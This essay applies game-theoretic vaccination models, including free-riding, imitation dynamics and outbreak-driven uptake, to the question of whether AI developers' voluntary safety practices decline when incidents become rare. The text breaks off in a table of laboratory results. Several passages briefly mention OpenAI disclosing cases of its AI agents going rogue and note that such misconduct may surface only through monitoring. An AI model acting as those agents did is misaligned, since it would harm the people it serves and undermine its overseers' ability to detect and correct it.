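# Does voluntary safety decline when accidents become rare? The vaccination game applied to AI developers

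## The claim and the four assumptions behind it

When a precaution works, people tend to see less evidence that they need it. When most parents vaccinate their children against measles, the disease becomes rare, and later parents weigh a trip to the clinic and a possible fever against an illness they have never seen. Some skip the vaccine, and if enough do, measles returns. Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025), in *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*, attribute the recent comebacks of measles and chickenpox to falling vaccination coverage. They add that people often refuse vaccines because they believe them to be dangerous or to work poorly, which is a different cause from the rarity of the disease.

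A similar worry applies to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test their models for dangerous abilities, monitor how people use them and publish some of what they find, and they began doing so before any law required it. If these measures work, serious accidents become rare, and the measures start to look like an expense with no visible benefit. The commentator Anton Leicht makes a related point about politics in *Against Wake-Up Calls*: people who expect an AI disaster to shock governments into action may wait in vain, because safeguards could prevent the harms that would shock them. Whether the developers would then relax their own safety measures is a separate question, and epidemiologists have a model that bears on it.

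### The vaccination game in words

*Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) sets out the model for childhood diseases. Each parent decides whether to vaccinate one child and considers only that child's interests. The vaccine's drawback is mostly the risk, real or imagined, of a side effect. The expected harm from refusing is the chance of infection times the harm that infection would do. The chance of infection depends on what other parents do, which makes the decision a game. When enough other children are immune, even a minute risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk from the disease, so a self-interested parent refuses. A population can then fail to eradicate a disease that it has the means to eradicate.

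This could happen quickly. Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball (2010), in *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs*, simulated a new, free vaccine against a measles-like disease. In the simulation, each year's children faced the level of infection left by earlier years. Nearly every parent vaccinated at first, but uptake (the share of actors who take a protective measure at a given time) dropped within two to five years. Uptake stayed fairly high if the disease was dangerous, but if it was mild, uptake swung widely from year to year, and in some runs whole cohorts went unvaccinated. The model also showed that a less effective precaution can keep more of its users. When the disease was dangerous, a less effective vaccine kept uptake higher, because infection never died out and parents always had a reason to vaccinate.

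The simulation assumes that parents are perfectly rational. Bauch and colleagues offer them as a baseline to compare real parents with, so the two to five years are a result of the model, not a forecast for an actual vaccination programme, and still less for a company.

Parents who refuse on these grounds are free-riding: they skip a precaution because other people's precautions already lower their own risk. They rely on herd immunity, the protection unvaccinated people get when too few people remain who can pass the infection on. *Public Goods Games in Disease Evolution and Spread* (2024) treats herd immunity as a public good, meaning that a community cannot exclude anyone from it and one person's protection does not reduce another's. In *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, Ntais and Talias (2026) count a refusal as free-riding when the burden of the precaution outweighs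 its benefit to the person refusing, but not its total benefit to that person and everyone else. They also warn against applying the label to everyone who stays away, since someone who distrusts doctors or cannot get to a clinic is not staying away because other people are immune.

Uptake can also fall without free-riding. Perceived risk is the chance and size of harm that an actor believes it faces, and it may differ from the true risk. *Statistical physics of vaccination*, a 2016 review of such models, attributes falling uptake partly to people forgetting past outbreaks once herd immunity holds. A reminder would help a parent who has forgotten how dangerous measles is, but not a free-rider, who may already judge the danger correctly.

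People remember or forget incidents, meaning events in which the hazard causes actual harm or an actual breach, such as a case of disease, a flood or a serious AI failure. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, use much the same definition for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They define an AI incident as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies. They classify an event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, as a hazard rather than an incident.

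A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. It can either raise or lower perceived risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur made riskier choices, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful. So a year of AI near misses without any harm might reassure developers or alarm them, depending on how they interpret those events.

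### What developers do, and what would count as a decline

A parent has one precaution to take or refuse. An AI developer has several and can drop one while keeping the rest. The main ones are:

- A safety framework, which is a published policy saying which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.
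- Tests for dangerous capabilities before release, for instance of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Frameworks commonly call for tests during training and after release as well.
- Monitoring of models in use, including filters that catch dangerous requests and checks on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are doing, both for customers and inside the company.
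- Published safety reports. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for one model. Anthropic's newer Risk Reports add a judgement of the overall risk and the company's reasons for going ahead, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI has also begun to publish accounts of its own agents' misbehaviour, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.
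- Outside assessment, in which a third party tests the models or checks whether the company has followed its own policy.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives some idea of uptake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, against twenty that had promised one at or after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. With only twelve companies, one company's change of mind moves uptake among them by about eight percentage points, which makes these figures much harder to interpret than vaccination registers, which average over very many parents.

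"Voluntary" also needs qualifying, because California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. But the provision that METR quotes concerns the thresholds that the developer itself uses, so the developer still chooses much of the content. A developer covered by the law can therefore weaken its framework, though it cannot legally drop it.

Counting published frameworks would therefore miss most of what matters. A practice has declined if the developer drops it, weakens it (for example, by running fewer tests or allowing less time for them), makes it conditional on something such as competitors' behavior, or keeps it on paper but stops doing it. A developer's promises and conduct can also change separately. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it weakened its promises by dropping a commitment to pause and recasting some stricter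 security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, but it lowered none of the safeguards already in place, according to Williams and Freund. The earlier promise was already weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them.

A decline in safety is hardest to see from outside when a developer keeps publishing safety reports but does less of the work behind them. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and a reader of the resulting reports has little way to tell a thorough test from a perfunctory one.

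A developer can drop a safety test without its voluntary safety declining. It may have replaced a poor test with a better one, or the hazard may be gone, as when health services stopped routine smallpox vaccination after the disease was eradicated. If a practice lapses while incidents are common, perhaps because a rival is about to release first, voluntary safety has declined, but rare accidents cannot be the reason.

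### The argument in four premises

Applied to any precaution, the reasoning of the vaccination game comes to this:

1. A precaution costs its adopter something even when nothing goes wrong.
2. Its felt benefit follows recent incidents.
3. It also lowers the risk of those who do not take it.
4. Actors move towards whatever has been paying better, for others or for themselves.

Conclusion: when incidents stop, uptake falls until they return.

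Few people would dispute premise 1. In the model of Bauch and colleagues, the perceived risk of the vaccine stays constant while the risk of infection shrinks, and the model's other results follow from that difference. For a developer, the equivalent burden is the staff and computing time that safeguards require and, above all, the delay they cause. Anthropic defended its 2026 revision by saying that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not. But this burden may not stay constant. It may grow as models become more capable and need stronger protection, and extra sales may offset part of it if customers prefer a reliable product.

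Premise 2 is a much bolder assumption. *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) assumes that the perceived chance of infection is proportional to the current number of cases. A parent who remembered the last epidemic or trusted a forecast of the next one would not fit this assumption, and AI developers don't seem to fit it either. The threats that their frameworks most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and companies began writing rules about AI-assisted biological weapons in 2023 without any such attack to react to. If foresight started these practices, it might also sustain them through a calm period. But it is easier to write a rule about a distant danger than to keep following it year after year, so foresight may not be enough. The claim probably depends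 more on this premise than on any other.

Premise 3 holds for vaccines because an immune child does not pass measles on. Such an effect on the risk or cost that others bear is called a spillover. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies invest too little in the robustness of the whole AI ecosystem because the benefits are diffuse and the costs concentrated. This supports the premise only indirectly, because Mengesha is writing about the shared capacity to respond once prevention has failed, which he or she thinks existing frameworks neglect in favor of prevention. The argument does not imply that one developer's tests make a rival's model any safer.

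The conclusion does not strictly need premise 3, though. A householder whose storm shutters protect nobody else may still stop putting them up after ten calm years, and premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough to explain why. Spillover matters because it means an actor can stop without making a mistake, since other people's care keeps the risk low, the actor saves the cost of precautions, and much of the added danger falls on somebody else.

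Premise 4 describes how actors change their choices. In the model of Bauch and Bhattacharyya, people compare themselves with others at a steady rate. A person who meets someone with a different strategy and a better payoff may switch, and is more likely to do so when the expected gain is larger. Theorists call this imitation dynamics. Actors can also repeat whichever of their own past choices turned out well, which is called self-imitation or, mostly in vaccination research, self-learning. *Optimal governance and implementation of vaccination programmes to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* lists self-learning and social learning as two ways to model the decision. In a quiet period, both rules favour skipping the precaution, because actors who skipped it came to no harm and saved money. Copying others requires some knowledge of what they do and how it has turned out, and AI companies do not publish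 everything.

The last words of the conclusion, "until they return", rest on a further assumption, that the first incident after a long calm will be mild enough for developers to respond in time. A measles outbreak can frighten parents into vaccinating while most children are still well. If the first AI incident were a catastrophe, the recovery in safety would come too late to help much.

### No quiet period so far

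The argument concerns what happens after incidents stop, but serious AI incidents were still frequent in 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database's editors added 109 entries between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July.

These totals are a poor measure of frequency. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that many new entries concern older events and that some clusters, such as a batch from Kosovo, reflect where the editors searched. The totals also include kinds of incidents that most safety frameworks are not about. Of the 148 entries, 27 concern scams and impersonation and 25 concern political influence operations. Only 11 fall in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

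Disclosures by the developers are more relevant. OpenAI published six cases of agents going rogue in September 2026 and four more in October. It rated two of the October cases critical, and it had taken months to discover and disclose them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. We can therefore use the developers' conduct so far to test the premises one at a time, but not yet to test the conclusion.

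The delay in those two cases suggests that AI misconduct can be harder to detect than measles. A sick child usually shows symptoms whether or not the parents believed in vaccination. An AI agent's misconduct may be discovered only because someone was monitoring it, so a developer that cuts back on monitoring will also record fewer incidents, and may take the lower count as a reason to cut further.

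## The vaccination game: free-riding and feedback

Parents can free-ride without misjudging any risk. Bauch and Earn showed why in 2004 with a few lines of algebra, using a static game that gives the level at which uptake settles but not how it changes over time. Bauch published a second model a year later that follows uptake over time. Both models end with too few vaccinated children, but they require different assumptions.

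### Where uptake comes to rest

The contagiousness of the disease enters the game as a single number, the basic reproduction number or R₀. Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019), in *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model*, define it as the number of people whom one infected person infects when everybody else is still susceptible. With an R₀ of 10, the first case leads to ten more. If half the population is immune, half of those infections never happen and the case leads to five. The disease dies out once each case leads to fewer than one new case, which requires that less than 1/R₀ of the population is susceptible. If newborns either get a perfect vaccine or never get one, uptake must therefore exceed

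1 − 1/R₀

This is the elimination threshold. For an R₀ of 10 it is 90%.

The model represents parents' opinion of the vaccine as the relative vaccine risk r, the perceived risk of harm from the vaccine divided by the perceived risk of harm from the infection. An r of 0.1 means parents think a dose is a tenth as dangerous as catching the disease. *The Vaccination Game on Networks* (Tjikundi and Broom, 2025) gives the payoffs in these units as −r for vaccinating and −π(p) for refusing, where π(p) is the probability that an unvaccinated person ever catches the disease when a share p of the population has had the vaccine. A parent gains by vaccinating when π(p) is greater than r.

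To work out π(p), follow the children whose parents refuse. They make up a share 1 − p of all births, and each of them stops being susceptible in one of two ways: by catching the disease, or by dying of something else without ever having caught it. As long as the disease persists at a steady level, each case must lead to exactly one new case, so the susceptible share of the population must be exactly 1/R₀. This is true whatever the uptake. More vaccination means fewer infections, but the susceptible share stays where it is. The model also assumes that births balance deaths and that everyone has the same chance of dying in a given year. So the people who die still susceptible, counted against all births, also come to 1/R₀. Out of 1 − p unvaccinated births, then, 1/R₀ escape the disease for life, and the rest catch it:

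π(p) = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − p))

With an R₀ of 10 and no vaccination, 90% of people catch the disease. An unvaccinated person's risk is still 80% at 50% uptake, then falls to 50% at 80% uptake, 33% at 85%, and zero at 90%. Vaccinating the first half of the population therefore lowers the risk to those who refuse by only 10 percentage points, while going from 80% to 90% uptake lowers it by 50, so free-riding becomes attractive quite suddenly, once uptake is already high.

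If π(p) exceeds r, more parents choose the vaccine, which lowers π(p). If r exceeds π(p), fewer do. Uptake comes to rest where the two are equal, and solving for p gives

p∗ = 1 − 1/(R₀(1 − r))

At this point, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, no parent can do better by changing only their own choice. *Statistical physics of vaccination* reports that the game has only one such point and that uptake moves towards it from above or below.

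The formula differs from the elimination threshold only by the factor 1 − r. Voluntary uptake therefore falls short of the threshold whenever parents see any risk in the vaccine at all, but if they see only a small one, it falls short by very little. For an R₀ of 10:

| Relative vaccine risk r | Voluntary uptake p∗ | Shortfall from the 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | none |
| 0.01 | 89.9% | 0.1 points |
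| 0.1 | 88.9% | 1.1 points |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 50% | 40 points |
| 0.9 or more | 0% | 90 points |

The last column is also the number of infections per hundred births, because the unvaccinated share, 1 − p, times their risk, π(p), equals the threshold minus the uptake. Without a vaccine, there would be 90 infections per hundred births. At r = 0.1 there are 1.1, so selfish parents prevent nearly 99% of infections but never eliminate the rest.

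At the equilibrium, everyone expects the same harm, r, whether from the vaccine or from the disease. If exactly 90% vaccinated, the disease would be gone and the average harm would be 0.9r. Free-riding therefore adds a tenth of r to the average harm, or r/R₀ in general, which is small for a very contagious disease with a fairly safe vaccine. But this comparison leaves out that later generations can stop vaccinating once the disease is eradicated, which may be the largest gain from eradication.

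Bauch and Earn also studied vaccine scares, in which r jumps. They concluded that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce uptake more if the disease is more contagious. The formula gives this result for severe scares but not for milder ones. If r rises from 0.1 to 1, uptake falls from 88.9% to zero for an R₀ of 10, and from 44.4% to zero for an R₀ of 2. If r rises only to 0.5, uptake falls by about nine points for the more contagious disease but still falls to zero for the less contagious one, because parents can more easily hope to avoid that disease.

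They found that uptake is hard to restore after a scare, even if parents come to see the vaccine as much safer again. Suppose r rises to 2 during the scare and then returns to 0.1, with R₀ at 10. During the scare, refusing is better than vaccinating by at least 1.1 (in units of the harm from one infection), however many others refuse, because the risk of infection cannot rise above 0.9. Afterwards vaccinating is better, but its advantage shrinks as parents return, from 0.8 when nobody is vaccinated to 0.23 at 85% uptake and 0.07 at 88%.

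The static game assumes that parents know how the disease spreads and that they weigh the vaccine against the lifetime risk of infection, not last month's cases. So the game doesn't need premise 2, that the felt benefit of a precaution follows recent incidents, and it doesn't need anyone to forget past outbreaks. It depends entirely on premise 3, that a precaution also lowers the risk of those who skip it. Premise 3 fails for tetanus, which people catch from soil and dirty wounds and not from each other. One person's tetanus shot doesn't change a neighbour's risk, so a well-informed parent who thinks the shot is worth getting today has no reason to stop, however many neighbours have had theirs.

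The game also assumes that everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else, which suits measles better than smallpox. Perisic and Bauch (2009) found in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* that self-interested vaccination can contain a disease that passes only between a few close contacts.

Even if its assumptions hold, the static game supports only part of the conclusion drawn from the four premises. It predicts that uptake stops slightly below the threshold and that cases continue at a low, steady rate. A decline after incidents stop, followed by a return, requires a model in which uptake changes over time.

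### How uptake moves

Bauch's model of 2005 has less knowledgeable parents. They judge the danger of the disease by how much of it there is at the moment, and they copy one another. In the compact notation that Bauch and Bhattacharyya used later, the model's equation for behaviour is

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(L − ω)

Here x is uptake, or more exactly the share of parents who currently favour the vaccine. A vaccinated child stays vaccinated, so when parents change their minds, only future babies are affected. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes.

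L is the incidence of the disease, the number of new cases in a given period. ω is the relative cost of the vaccine, which combines how bad parents think the vaccine is, how bad they think the infection is, and how large a risk they infer from a given number of cases. The equation subtracts ω from L, so ω must be in the same units and is easiest to read as a break-even number of cases. Uptake rises when incidence is above ω, because the vaccine then looks like the better choice, and falls when incidence is below ω.

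The factor x(1 − x) comes from copying. Parents reconsider only when they meet someone who chose differently, and such meetings are most common when opinion is evenly split. The factor is 0.25 at 50% uptake, 0.048 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%. κ sets the overall pace. It is larger if parents compare themselves with others more often, switch more readily for a given gain, or give the infection more weight. Notation varies between versions of the model. Chang and colleagues write the bracket as −1 + ωI, where I is the share of people currently infected and ω measures how strongly parents respond to it.

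If the disease disappears, L = 0 and the equation becomes dx/dt = −κωx(1 − x). The decline is easier to follow using the odds, x/(1 − x), which are the number of vaccinating parents for each one who refuses. The log-odds change at the rate (dx/dt)/(x(1 − x)) = −κω, so they fall linearly and the odds shrink by the same percentage every year.

If κω is 0.5 a year, a round number chosen for illustration, uptake falls from 95% to 80% in ln(19/4)/0.5 = 3.1 years. The 19 and 4 are the numbers of vaccinating parents per refuser at those two levels. Starting from 95%, uptake reaches 50% after 5.9 years and 20% after 8.7. Halving κω would double these times.

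The decline starts slowly. Uptake that begins at 99.9% takes 7.9 years to fall to 95%, then only another 3.1 years to fall to 80%. Several years of high and nearly constant uptake are therefore weak evidence that the incentive to vaccinate is still intact.

When uptake is exactly 100%, it stays there even if each parent would do better to skip the vaccine, because there is nobody to copy who skipped it and did well. A single refuser is enough to start the decline. A large population will always have one, but a small group, such as the AI companies with published safety frameworks, may well have none. The smooth curve is a poor guide to such a group, but the first defector probably matters there too.

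This calculation didn't use herd immunity, so the decline doesn't require premise 3, just as it didn't for the householder with the storm shutters. The static game needs premise 3 but not premise 2. A fall in uptake after a calm period fits both free-riding and fading fear, so we can't tell from the fall alone which of them caused it.

### Why uptake overshoots

The disease has its own equation, which forms a feedback loop with the equation for vaccination. More cases lead to more vaccination, which leads to fewer cases. This loop often fails to settle at a steady level because vaccination affects the disease after a long delay.

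Suppose again that R₀ is 10, that people live for 75 years on average, and that uptake has been 95% for so long that the disease is gone and only 5% of the population is susceptible. Then parents start to copy refusers at κω = 0.5. Uptake falls below the elimination threshold of 90% after a year and a half, but the disease cannot yet spread because most people alive were vaccinated earlier. It can spread only when the susceptible share reaches 10%, which takes about ten years because unvaccinated babies add to that share slowly. By then, only about one newborn in ten is getting the vaccine.

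The recovery also comes late. Uptake keeps falling while the outbreak grows from a few cases, and stops falling only when incidence reaches ω. Uptake is then at its lowest, so the number of susceptible children is still growing, and so is the epidemic. If incidence then stayed at three times ω, uptake would take about three and a half years to climb from 10% back to 80%. Parents eventually overshoot in the other direction, because they keep switching to the vaccine as long as incidence is above ω, even after uptake has passed the level that would hold the disease steady. Incidence then drops below ω, and uptake starts to fall again.

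*Statistical physics of vaccination* simulates a measles-like disease using a related model in which parents do not copy one another. In the simulation, 75% of parents always vaccinate, and most of the rest vaccinate if they remember enough recent cases, with a memory that averages four months. After about 150 years, the simulation settles into a regular cycle, with an epidemic roughly every twelve years. Uptake reaches 96% when people are most afraid. Keeping it above about 93% would eliminate the disease, but uptake falls again and averages less than 80%.

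Whether the swings continue or die away depends mainly on how strongly and how quickly parents react. Chang and colleagues explain that uptake in Bauch's model settles if parents copy each other slowly or respond weakly to the number of cases. Incidence then stays at exactly ω, so the disease never disappears. If parents copy quickly and respond strongly, uptake and disease cycle indefinitely, and faster copying makes the cycles larger. If the vaccine seems so bad, or the disease so mild, that ω is above the incidence before there was a vaccine, hardly anyone ever adopts the vaccine.

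Quick reactions make matters worse, even though a delay causes the trouble, because in Bauch's equation the number of cases determines how fast uptake changes rather than what level it should reach. After a bad epidemic, many parents have switched to vaccinating, and they don't switch back until cases have been low for some time. The faster parents copy each other, the more uptake changes in the meantime.

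Copying speed has a different effect in a variant in *Statistical physics of vaccination*, where parents become more afraid of the vaccine as more children get it, because they hear of more side effects. Each level of disease therefore has a matching level of uptake, and very fast copying removes the delay by keeping uptake close to that level. Uptake cycles only at middling speeds and settles when copying is slower or faster. Slowness can also keep uptake from overreacting. When Bauch and Bhattacharyya took copying out of their model, uptake jumped at every small change in the number of cases and became too erratic.

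The swings can be irregular. In *Imitation dynamics in vaccination under partial and temporary immune protection*, Doutor, Castelhano and colleagues (2026) gradually increased the speed of copying in a similar model. Uptake settled at first, then began to cycle. The cycles took two rounds to repeat, then four, and finally became chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start led to a very different course later. They also varied how long immunity lasts, and found chaos almost only when it was close to lifelong. Uptake is steadier if immunity wears off because, as with a less effective vaccine, infection never quite goes away.

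Poor protection does not always increase uptake. Doutor and colleagues model a vaccine that gives temporary immunity. If the vaccine seems to have little downside, everyone vaccinates, though the disease persists. If the downside seems large, parents soon stop vaccinating entirely. The model's numbers are illustrative (an infection lasts about a year and a life 35 years), so the directions of these effects are more informative than the exact points at which behaviour changes.

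### A new vaccine, cohort by cohort

In the imitation equation, the modeler sets the speed of decline by choosing κω. Bauch and colleagues got their figure of two to five years from a 2010 simulation in which parents neither imitate others nor forget anything. The players are successive yearly cohorts of children, and each cohort's parents choose the best response to what earlier and later parents do. The speed of decline in this simulation depends on the disease, through how quickly the first vaccinated children begin to protect the next ones.

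In the first few years, parents vaccinate because the disease is still common and their children would probably catch it young, when it is most dangerous. Eventually, the children already vaccinated protect later ones well enough that some parents do better to refuse. This happens long before the whole population is immune, because small children mix mostly with other small children, the group that has been getting the vaccine.

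Later parents cannsimply do the same, because each year's parents who skip the vaccine leave less protection for children born later and make an epidemic more likely while those children are still at a vulnerable age. Later parents therefore tend to go back to vaccinating. In this model, uptake recovers because parents anticipate the epidemic, whereas in Bauch's earlier model they respond only after cases appear.

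To find the equilibrium, the researchers adjusted each year's uptake up or down a thousand times, according to which choice had the better outcome given everyone else's. They then checked the result by letting small groups try fifty random alternatives. They ran eight scenarios, which combined a dangerous or a milder disease, a vaccine that works in 95% or 70% of children, and a few cases from abroad or none. Free-riding appeared early in all eight, so it is unlikely to depend on one particular setting. However, Bauch and colleagues say that models with perfectly rational parents tend to predict more extreme swings than real populations show.

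When the disease was dangerous, a low but constant rate of infections from abroad made vaccine uptake vary less from year to year and depend less on the exact risk of the vaccine. A few imported cases keep the risk to an unvaccinated child from falling to zero. Outbreaks also became moderately more frequent.

In the simulation, the largest vaccine risk that parents will accept also falls over time. With the less effective vaccine, parents tolerated a fairly high risk for the first seven years if the disease was dangerous, but only for the first year if it was milder. A risk that parents accepted when the programme began can therefore become unacceptable a few years later, even though neither the vaccine nor the disease has changed.

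### Calm periods without a decline

Imported cases sustain uptake by keeping L above zero. Uptake would also hold if parents kept fearing the disease when L is zero. Suppose they always act as if there were b more cases than there are, because they expect the disease to come back. The bracket in the equation becomes L + b − ω, and in a calm period the log-odds of uptake fall at the rate κ(ω − b) instead of κω. This slows the decline, and if b is greater than ω, uptake keeps rising even with no cases.

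The models in *Statistical physics of vaccination* contain the same idea in other forms. If some parents vaccinate regardless of the number of cases, voluntary vaccination can eliminate the disease only if these parents alone exceed the elimination threshold. In the variant where fear of the vaccine grows with the number of doses, the fear of the disease that remains at zero cases must be strong enough to keep vaccination above that threshold. This is harder to achieve for measles, where the threshold is above 90%, than for a hazard that moderate precaution can suppress.

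A health service can also sustain parents' fear of a disease when cases are rare. One model in the review adds a service that warns parents about the disease at a constant rate, regardless of the number of cases. It persuades some refusers directly, without their having to meet a vaccinating parent first. If the campaign is weak, the disease persists and uptake may still cycle. With a stronger campaign, uptake settles above the elimination threshold, and with a very strong one everybody vaccinates. The campaign has to continue after the disease has gone because parents in the model have no other reason to keep vaccinating.

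## What vaccination records show

Vaccination records support the models' prediction that uptake rises when a disease returns, though the rise is usually small. They give much less support to the prediction that uptake falls when the disease is rare, because in the best-studied declines in uptake, parents avoided the vaccine for reasons other than the disease's rarity.

### Two vaccine scares in England and Wales

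In 1974, British media began to report alleged dangers of the pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine then in use. Uptake fell to 30% by 1978 and did not reach 91% until 1992, according to Fu and colleagues. Large outbreaks accompanied the decline. A second scare began in 1998, over a supposed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Uptake fell much less and the outbreaks were smaller, but by 2008 measles was endemic again, meaning it was once more circulating continuously.

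Bauch and Bhattacharyya used both scares to test the imitation model. They were puzzled that uptake took four or five years to reach its lowest point when the intense media coverage had come immediately, and they suspected that refusal had to spread from parent to parent. So they compared four models. In the first, parents copy each other and respond to the number of cases. The second includes only the copying, and the third only the response to cases. The fourth includes neither, so uptake depends only on how dangerous parents think the vaccine is.

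None of the four models explains why parents came to fear the vaccine, so Bauch and Bhattacharyya had to assume how that fear rose and fell. They tried five curves. In the simplest, perceived vaccine risk jumps when the scare starts and then declines in a straight line. In the most flexible, it climbs gradually, stays high for a while and declines gradually, and the modeller can adjust the length of each phase. This gave twenty combinations of model and curve for each scare, which they scored with a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra adjustable number. They ran the comparison twice, first with the recorded cases and then with cases from a simulated epidemic.

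The model with both copying and feedback did better than its rivals under the four simpler curves, for both scares. Under the most flexible curve, the model with neither did better in three of the four comparisons (two scares, each with recorded and simulated cases). This seriously limits the result, because if parents' fear of the vaccine can take almost any course, it can explain the records by itself, and nobody measured what course it really took. The records also cover only eighteen years for pertussis and fifteen for MMR, so a curve with five adjustable numbers can follow them closely even if it is wrong. Bauch and Bhattacharyya accept that they cannot say which model is best. They claim only that copying and feedback improve the fit while adding little or no complexity.

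Better evidence for feedback comes from small bumps in the pertussis record between 1982 and 1987, while uptake was recovering. Cases peaked twice, and uptake surged shortly after each peak. A smooth change in parents' fear of the vaccine would not produce surges at those moments. The model reproduced both surges, but they were too large and the first came a year early.

The researchers also tested the model's forecasts by fitting it to the early years of each scare, using the simplest curve, and comparing its predictions with what happened next. For pertussis, it did badly with data up to 1977, but once they added the big epidemic of 1978, it predicted both uptake and cases fairly well for the next ten years. For MMR, it had little success until 2005, when uptake was already clearly recovering. The model was useful for predicting the recovery only after parents had been refusing the vaccine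 for years, and it cannot predict when a scare will start.

The model fits the full records only if perceived vaccine risk jumps 27-fold at the start of the pertussis scare and about fourfold at the start of the MMR scare. These numbers come from fitting the model, not from surveys of parents. The pertussis figure may well be too high, because the model overestimates the first epidemic and a larger jump in perceived risk helps offset that error.

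Fu and colleagues have another explanation for the slow recovery. In their simulations, uptake collapses when the perceived cost of the vaccine passes a certain point, and it returns only when the cost has fallen well below that point. If so, restoring parents' confidence to its level before the collapse would not be enough. But this happens only when the vaccine's effectiveness is below some threshold, so the explanation fits a very effective vaccine less well.

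Bauch and Bhattacharyya note in passing that when there is no scare, uptake is roughly constant for long stretches of many historical records. Rarity alone did not start either decline. It may have made the scares worse, since parents who seldom see whooping cough have less reason to accept a vaccine they distrust, but we can't tell from two scares how parents would have reacted if the disease had been common. If AI developers resemble these parents, a calm period might not be enough to make them relax. Something would also have to make their precautions look more costly, such as a rival that gains customers by skipping them.

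### Do outbreaks bring parents back?

Oster (2016), in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, tested whether disease outbreaks raise vaccination rates. Oster matched pertussis cases in US counties with vaccination records for children starting kindergarten, at about age five, and compared each county with itself over time. After the largest outbreaks (the top 5%), the vaccination rate among the next year's entrants was 1.2 percentage points higher. Because few children were unvaccinated, this increase amounts to 28% of them. Vaccination rates showed no such rise in the year before an outbreak, which suggests that the outbreaks caused it.

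The parents who responded were not reacting to a real change in risk, since more cases in one year generally did not mean more cases in later years. The largest outbreaks were followed by a much smaller increase the next year, which did not last into the year after. A well-informed free-rider would already have accounted for the chance of an outbreak and would have little reason to change their decision after seeing one. Oster suggests that many parents treat the risk as zero until they hear of a case. The published version, *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2017), concludes that a model of parents as "both myopic and irrational" fits best.

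This is good evidence for premise 2, that the felt benefit of a precaution follows recent incidents, but not for the imitation model's assumption that perceived risk is proportional to the number of cases. In Oster's data, about five cases raised uptake by 0.4 points and about 150 cases raised it by 1.2, so thirty times as many cases had only three times the effect. Publicity also mattered, as the response was larger in counties that routinely told the media about outbreaks. Google searches for the disease and its vaccine rose, then fell back within a month or two.

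Parents of younger children respond similarly. Schaller, Schulkind and Shapiro (2017), in *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization*, studied pertussis outbreaks that happened during pregnancy or a baby's first two months. More babies in the affected states then got their first pertussis vaccine on time, with most of the increase in poorer families. Uptake of other vaccines rose by almost as much, but only for those usually given at the same visit. This suggests that the obstacle for many of these parents was the trip to the clinic rather than opposition to vaccines. Oster found no such spillover to other vaccines, perhaps because parents of five-year-olds were catching up on one missing dose.

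Washington State is the main counterexample. It had a pertussis epidemic from October 2011 to December 2012, with the highest rates among infants. Wolf's *The Impact of the 2011-2012 Pertussis Epidemic on Infant Vaccination in Washington* compared the share of infants who were up to date just before the epidemic with the share a year later. The share did not increase, as Healio's *Pertussis vaccination rates unchanged after epidemic* (2014) reported. A before-and-after comparison within one state can miss an epidemic's effect if uptake would otherwise have fallen, and Oster's design is less prone to this error. Still, given the Washington result, it would be unwise to count on incidents to restore a precaution.

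### Free-riding in the laboratory

Records of real vaccinations mix several motives. Lim and Zhang (2020) tried to isolate free-riding in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*. They had 384 students in Hong Kong play the static game for money. In each of twenty rounds, the computer put players into new groups of eight. Everyone started with 80 units and could buy a "shield" for 5. Players without a shield could "turn red" and lose units. They knew exactly how this risk fell as more of the others bought shields, and that it was zero if enough did.

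The game had four versions, which differed in how many shields were needed for herd immunity and how much an infected player lost. The predictions in the table assume that every player buys a shield with the same probability and that no player could do better by changing their own.

| Shields needed | Loss if infected | Uptake: predicted | Uptake: actual | Herd immunity: predicted | Herd immunity: actual |
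|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 8 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 9% |
| 4 of 8 | 40 | 52% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| 6 of 8 | 16 | 68% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
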